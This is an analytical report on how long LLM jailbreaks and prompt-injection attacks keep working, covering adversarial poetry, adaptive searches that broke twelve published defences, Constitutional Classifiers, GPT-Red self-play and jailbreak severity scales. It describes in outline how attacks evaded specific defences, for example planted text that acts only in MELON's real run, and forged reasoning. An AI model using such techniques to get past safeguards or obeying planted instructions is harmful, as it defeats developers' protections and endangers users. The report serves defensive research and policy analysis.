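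However, HiddenLayer acknowledged that some models needed small adjustments to the prompt, so the exact string did not transfer to them even though the idea did. The company sells protection against such attacks, and it listed the affected models without measuring success rates on a standard set of requests. Its claim is about models from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether the template still works.

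Writing harmful requests as poems is the clearest example of an attack idea that transfers between models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues sent 20 such poems to 25 models from nine developers. The average success rate was 62%, but all 20 poems worked on one model and none worked on another.

Each poem transferred between models, but it contains only one request, so an attacker who wants something else needs a new poem. Rewriting requests as verse does work across many requests. When the researchers had a language model turn 1,200 other harmful requests into verse, these succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same requests in prose.

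To test whether poetry still works as an attack on an updated model, researchers would need to write new poems, because resending the 20 original ones would test only those strings. They would also need to send the same requests in prose to check whether the model had become stricter in general.

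## Can any attack last?

A search procedure is the most likely to last, followed by an idea and then a fixed string. Since 2025, however, some developers have made searching much harder, at least for the requests they consider most dangerous.

### Fixed strings

An attack string can keep working indefinitely on an open-weight model that someone runs with unchanged settings. On a hosted model, it works until the developer discovers and blocks it, or until an unrelated update breaks it.

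Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who are campaigning for a better reporting system, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. This fits the experiments in which a filter learned to block a whole method from a few examples. But the report has to reach someone who will act on it. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that involve such weapons, but they require confidentiality agreements. These may prevent a researcher from telling a second company that the same prompt works on its model, so a prompt can stop working at one company and keep working at another.

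Publishing an attack doesn't guarantee that developers will block it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) says his team at UK AISI broke one company's model in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. He doesn't say whether they reworded it, so this may show that the idea behind the attack still worked, rather than the exact prompt.

### Ideas

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by a new set of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists the most successful strategies, which included ciphers, role-play and replacing sensitive words with innocent ones. Attackers had used ciphers and role-play since at least 2023, and both still worked after two years of updates, although the participants had to write new prompts to use them.

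A developer can also make an attack idea harder to use, whatever its wording. Anthropic's early filters checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately. Some attackers got past the prompt filter by scattering pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text. Others got past the reply filter by having the model answer in code names or riddles, which looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the prompt. This makes both tricks harder, because the pieces of the request usually come back together once the model starts to answer.

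An attack idea that survives may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could design a version that reduces accuracy less.

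### Search procedures against twelve defences

The best evidence that attack procedures last comes from Nasr and colleagues, who adapted general search methods to attack each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing fixed attacks or weak searches. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

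| Defence | Approach | What it was meant to stop | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes to the prompt | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
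| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Prompt injection | Worked in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

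The three defences that change the prompt failed in similar ways. RPO uses an optimisation algorithm to find a protective instruction that stops a collection of known attacks. The adaptive search got past it with prompts such as a request for material for a spy thriller, a familiar hand-crafted idea. It got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step the model had to finish before it could carry out the repeated request. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences, so the defences had blocked particular prompts without closing off any type of attack.

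In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the Prompt Guard filter cut the success rate of the best jailbreak from 87% to zero. The adaptive search succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the adaptive search was for prompt injections and could see the filter's confidence score. Even so, the earlier zero was clearly no guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

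Knowing how the MELON defence works makes it easier to attack. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes that action to planted text. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Given a full description of the defence, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

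The researchers also tested the defences against people, in a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Competitors planted text to hijack an AI agent, and collectively they beat every challenge. On a smaller set of scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets the best result from hundreds of people against one search with limited queries. The competition also tested prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

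Of the 12 defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks on both used probabilities that many commercial services don't return. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their results show that search procedures still worked against these defences, but not that searching will stay practical against stronger ones.

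### Does a working prompt always exist?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to think that some jailbreak will always exist. They treat a language model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the badly behaved part and *α* is its weight before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. Each sentence of the prompt then acts as evidence about which part is producing the text. If each sentence is *e*^*β* times as likely under the bad part as under the good one, the odds in favour of the bad part after *n* sentences are roughly

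*α* / (1 − *α*) × *e*^(*βn*)

If *α* is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds of the bad part, the two parts are about equally likely after 20 sentences, and after 30 the bad part is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. However small *α* is, a long enough prompt can make the bad part more likely than the good one.

The proof assumes that the model can be divided into two such parts and that *α* is greater than zero, so the result doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely. It also assumes that the attacker can send a prompt as long as the proof requires. Finally, the two parts must remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and the bad part must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. These last two assumptions are hard to check for a real model.

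Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show how hard the prompt is to find. The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part of the model would write, but an attacker has no way to get sentences from that part alone. Typing the 20 sentences in the example would take minutes, but there are far too many possible 20-sentence prompts to try them all, and an attacker might search for years without finding one that works. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer.

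The theorem also gives no reason to expect any particular attack to last. An update changes *α*, *β* and the two parts. If the assumptions still hold, some prompt will work on the new version, but it needn't resemble the one that worked before.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a less formal version of the argument. A model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, and no finite set of examples can define that boundary perfectly. CNAS adds that developers can still make the remaining gaps very hard to find.

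### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to do this. These safety classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes by following a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed. The list might permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic translates some examples into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same subject in many forms.

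Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

An updated version was more practical. It cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also required 23.7% more computing power.

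In the public test of such a system in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The test made the attackers' task easier in some ways. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of patching them as attacks came in.

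Cunningham and colleagues then compared four versions of the system. They gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It counted as universal if it did this for all eight.

| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
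|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage system saves money by checking every exchange with a small classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the activations the model already produces while writing its reply, which takes almost no extra computation. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged one query in 2,000.

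The reduction in computing is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If that system were as easy to break, per attempt, as the two-stage system, 198,000 independent attempts would yield at most one such vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The four versions also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the series.

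A universal jailbreak may exist even where the table shows zero. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A month after the paper appeared, UK AISI reported that Boundary Point Jailbreaking had beaten Anthropic's deployed classifiers, using more than three times as many queries as people had sent to the production system in testing.

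### Why monitoring weighs most on long searches

A provider can respond to the person sending the messages as well as to the messages themselves. Anthropic describes watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. The provider could also close their accounts.

The risk of losing the account grows with the number of queries an attack needs. If each query has an independent 0.1% chance of getting the account closed, an attack of *n* queries has a 0.999^*n* chance of finishing.

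| Attack | Queries | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A template that already works | 1 | 99.9% |
| PAIR, at its usual limit for one request | 90 | 91% |
| Random search, at its limit for one run | 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |

An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries would have practically no chance. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real risk would vary from query to query, but the total risk always grows as the search continues. Searches against classifiers are especially exposed because the attacker has to send many messages that get blocked to find the boundary between blocked and allowed ones, and each blocked message is a signal to the provider.

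Monitoring does little against someone who copies a finished jailbreak and uses it once. It also misses searches such as GCG, which run on the attacker's own copy of an open model. And it works less well if the provider can't tell that several accounts belong to the same person.

This kind of monitoring can also cause problems for other users. A toxicologist or a security researcher may set off classifiers every day for good reasons, which is a reason to investigate accounts before closing them. Anthropic gives no figures for how many attacks the monitoring has stopped.

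### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also make searching harder by training the model against attacks that a search finds. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Models became more robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and then only against attacks of the kind it generated.

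OpenAI has applied this approach to language models on a large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection but also through jailbreaks. It learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender train together:

1. The training system chooses a task for the defender, a harmful goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker can insert text, such as one search result.
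2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. The system checks that the attacker's final version follows the rules and inserts it into the defender's task.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
5. The system updates both models, and the process repeats.

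The defender must also finish its task, so it can't earn the full reward by refusing everything. The attacker trains against many defenders at once, so it learns to look for each model's weaknesses instead of memorising those of a single opponent. OpenAI says the training used about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection contest, with goals and settings that differed from those in its training. GPT-Red found working attacks in more of these scenarios than human attackers or GPT-5.5 did. It also found attacks that worked on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and on a real vending machine run by an AI system.

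One of its attacks inserted text that imitated the target's private reasoning, so the target treated the attacker's instructions as its own earlier reasoning. Ye and colleagues studied the same weakness using justifications written in the style of a model's reasoning. A search procedure can therefore find a technique that people also use, which makes it harder for a developer to stop the technique by blocking known examples.

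For defenders, it matters more whether the training protects a model against attacks it hasn't seen. Wallace and colleagues report that self-play made defenders more resistant to direct prompt injections in tests held out from training. The lower failure rate described earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks, is consistent with this. These are OpenAI's own results, and the researchers say robustness remains far from solved.

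The benefit for jailbreaks is less clear. FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that someone had found one through a different search, and that it got the model to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't show that the training failed at its main purpose, because GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection.

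### Is the effort increasing?

Davies measures progress by how long his team at UK AISI takes to find a universal jailbreak. He calls this a rough metric, but the times differ greatly.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Different requests to one model | 10 minutes for most harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
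| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The times in the first row show a more than 40-fold increase. The team was also developing better attacks during this period, so the defences may have improved by more than this increase suggests. But this compares only one pair of models, and by December 2025 the team had broken every model it had tested.

Davies argues that the improvement comes from companies' investment in safeguards and not from models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). The 30-fold difference in the second row of the table also supports this argument. A single model has the same general ability whatever the request, so the difference more likely comes from the extra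 protection that companies have built around biology.

Results on 2026 models don't show a continued rise in the hours needed to develop a jailbreak. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, developing a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange took hours, and extending it to long agentic tasks took days. CNAS links the faster discoveries to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, though it doesn't say whether UK AISI used that method in either case. The time experts need with advanced tools is also a poor guide to how long someone without those tools would need.

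FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak when it tested Fable 5. It sent fixed attacks, while UK AISI's experts spent days developing theirs. The safeguards may also have changed between the two tests, because Anthropic withdrew the model and released it again.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious. They block requests that fall within a "safety margin" around the forbidden ones, including some harmless security work. A developer can make an attacker's search harder this way, but legitimate users will have more of their requests refused.

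### Do severity ratings count how widely or how long an attack works?

A single jailbreak can now have serious consequences for a company. Within days of Fable 5's release, American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak, while the government treated it as serious, and they had no shared scale for comparing their assessments.

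Anthropic had restored access by early July, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). With the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale adds scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

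The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum doesn't yet recommend relying on the framework and has invited comments until December 21, 2026, a date Kumari's *Explained* also gives.

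Both frameworks therefore score how widely a jailbreak works across tasks, but neither has a score for how many models it works on. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN does count this. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested companies affected, *M* the share of models affected, *R* the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *F* the average quality of the answers. In the programme's own example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95.

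None of these schemes has a separate score for how long a jailbreak works. Anthropic's draft allows, but does not require, a higher final rating when there is no quick fix. A jailbreak's rating can also fall while it still works, because both Anthropic and the Forum measure capability gain against the tools available when they assess it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

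0DIN's score would reflect the effect of updates only if someone repeated the tests. If patches left the example jailbreak working on only two models, both from one company, its score would fall from 6.95 to 5.2. Comparing scores from different dates would give a rough measure of how well the jailbreak had lasted.
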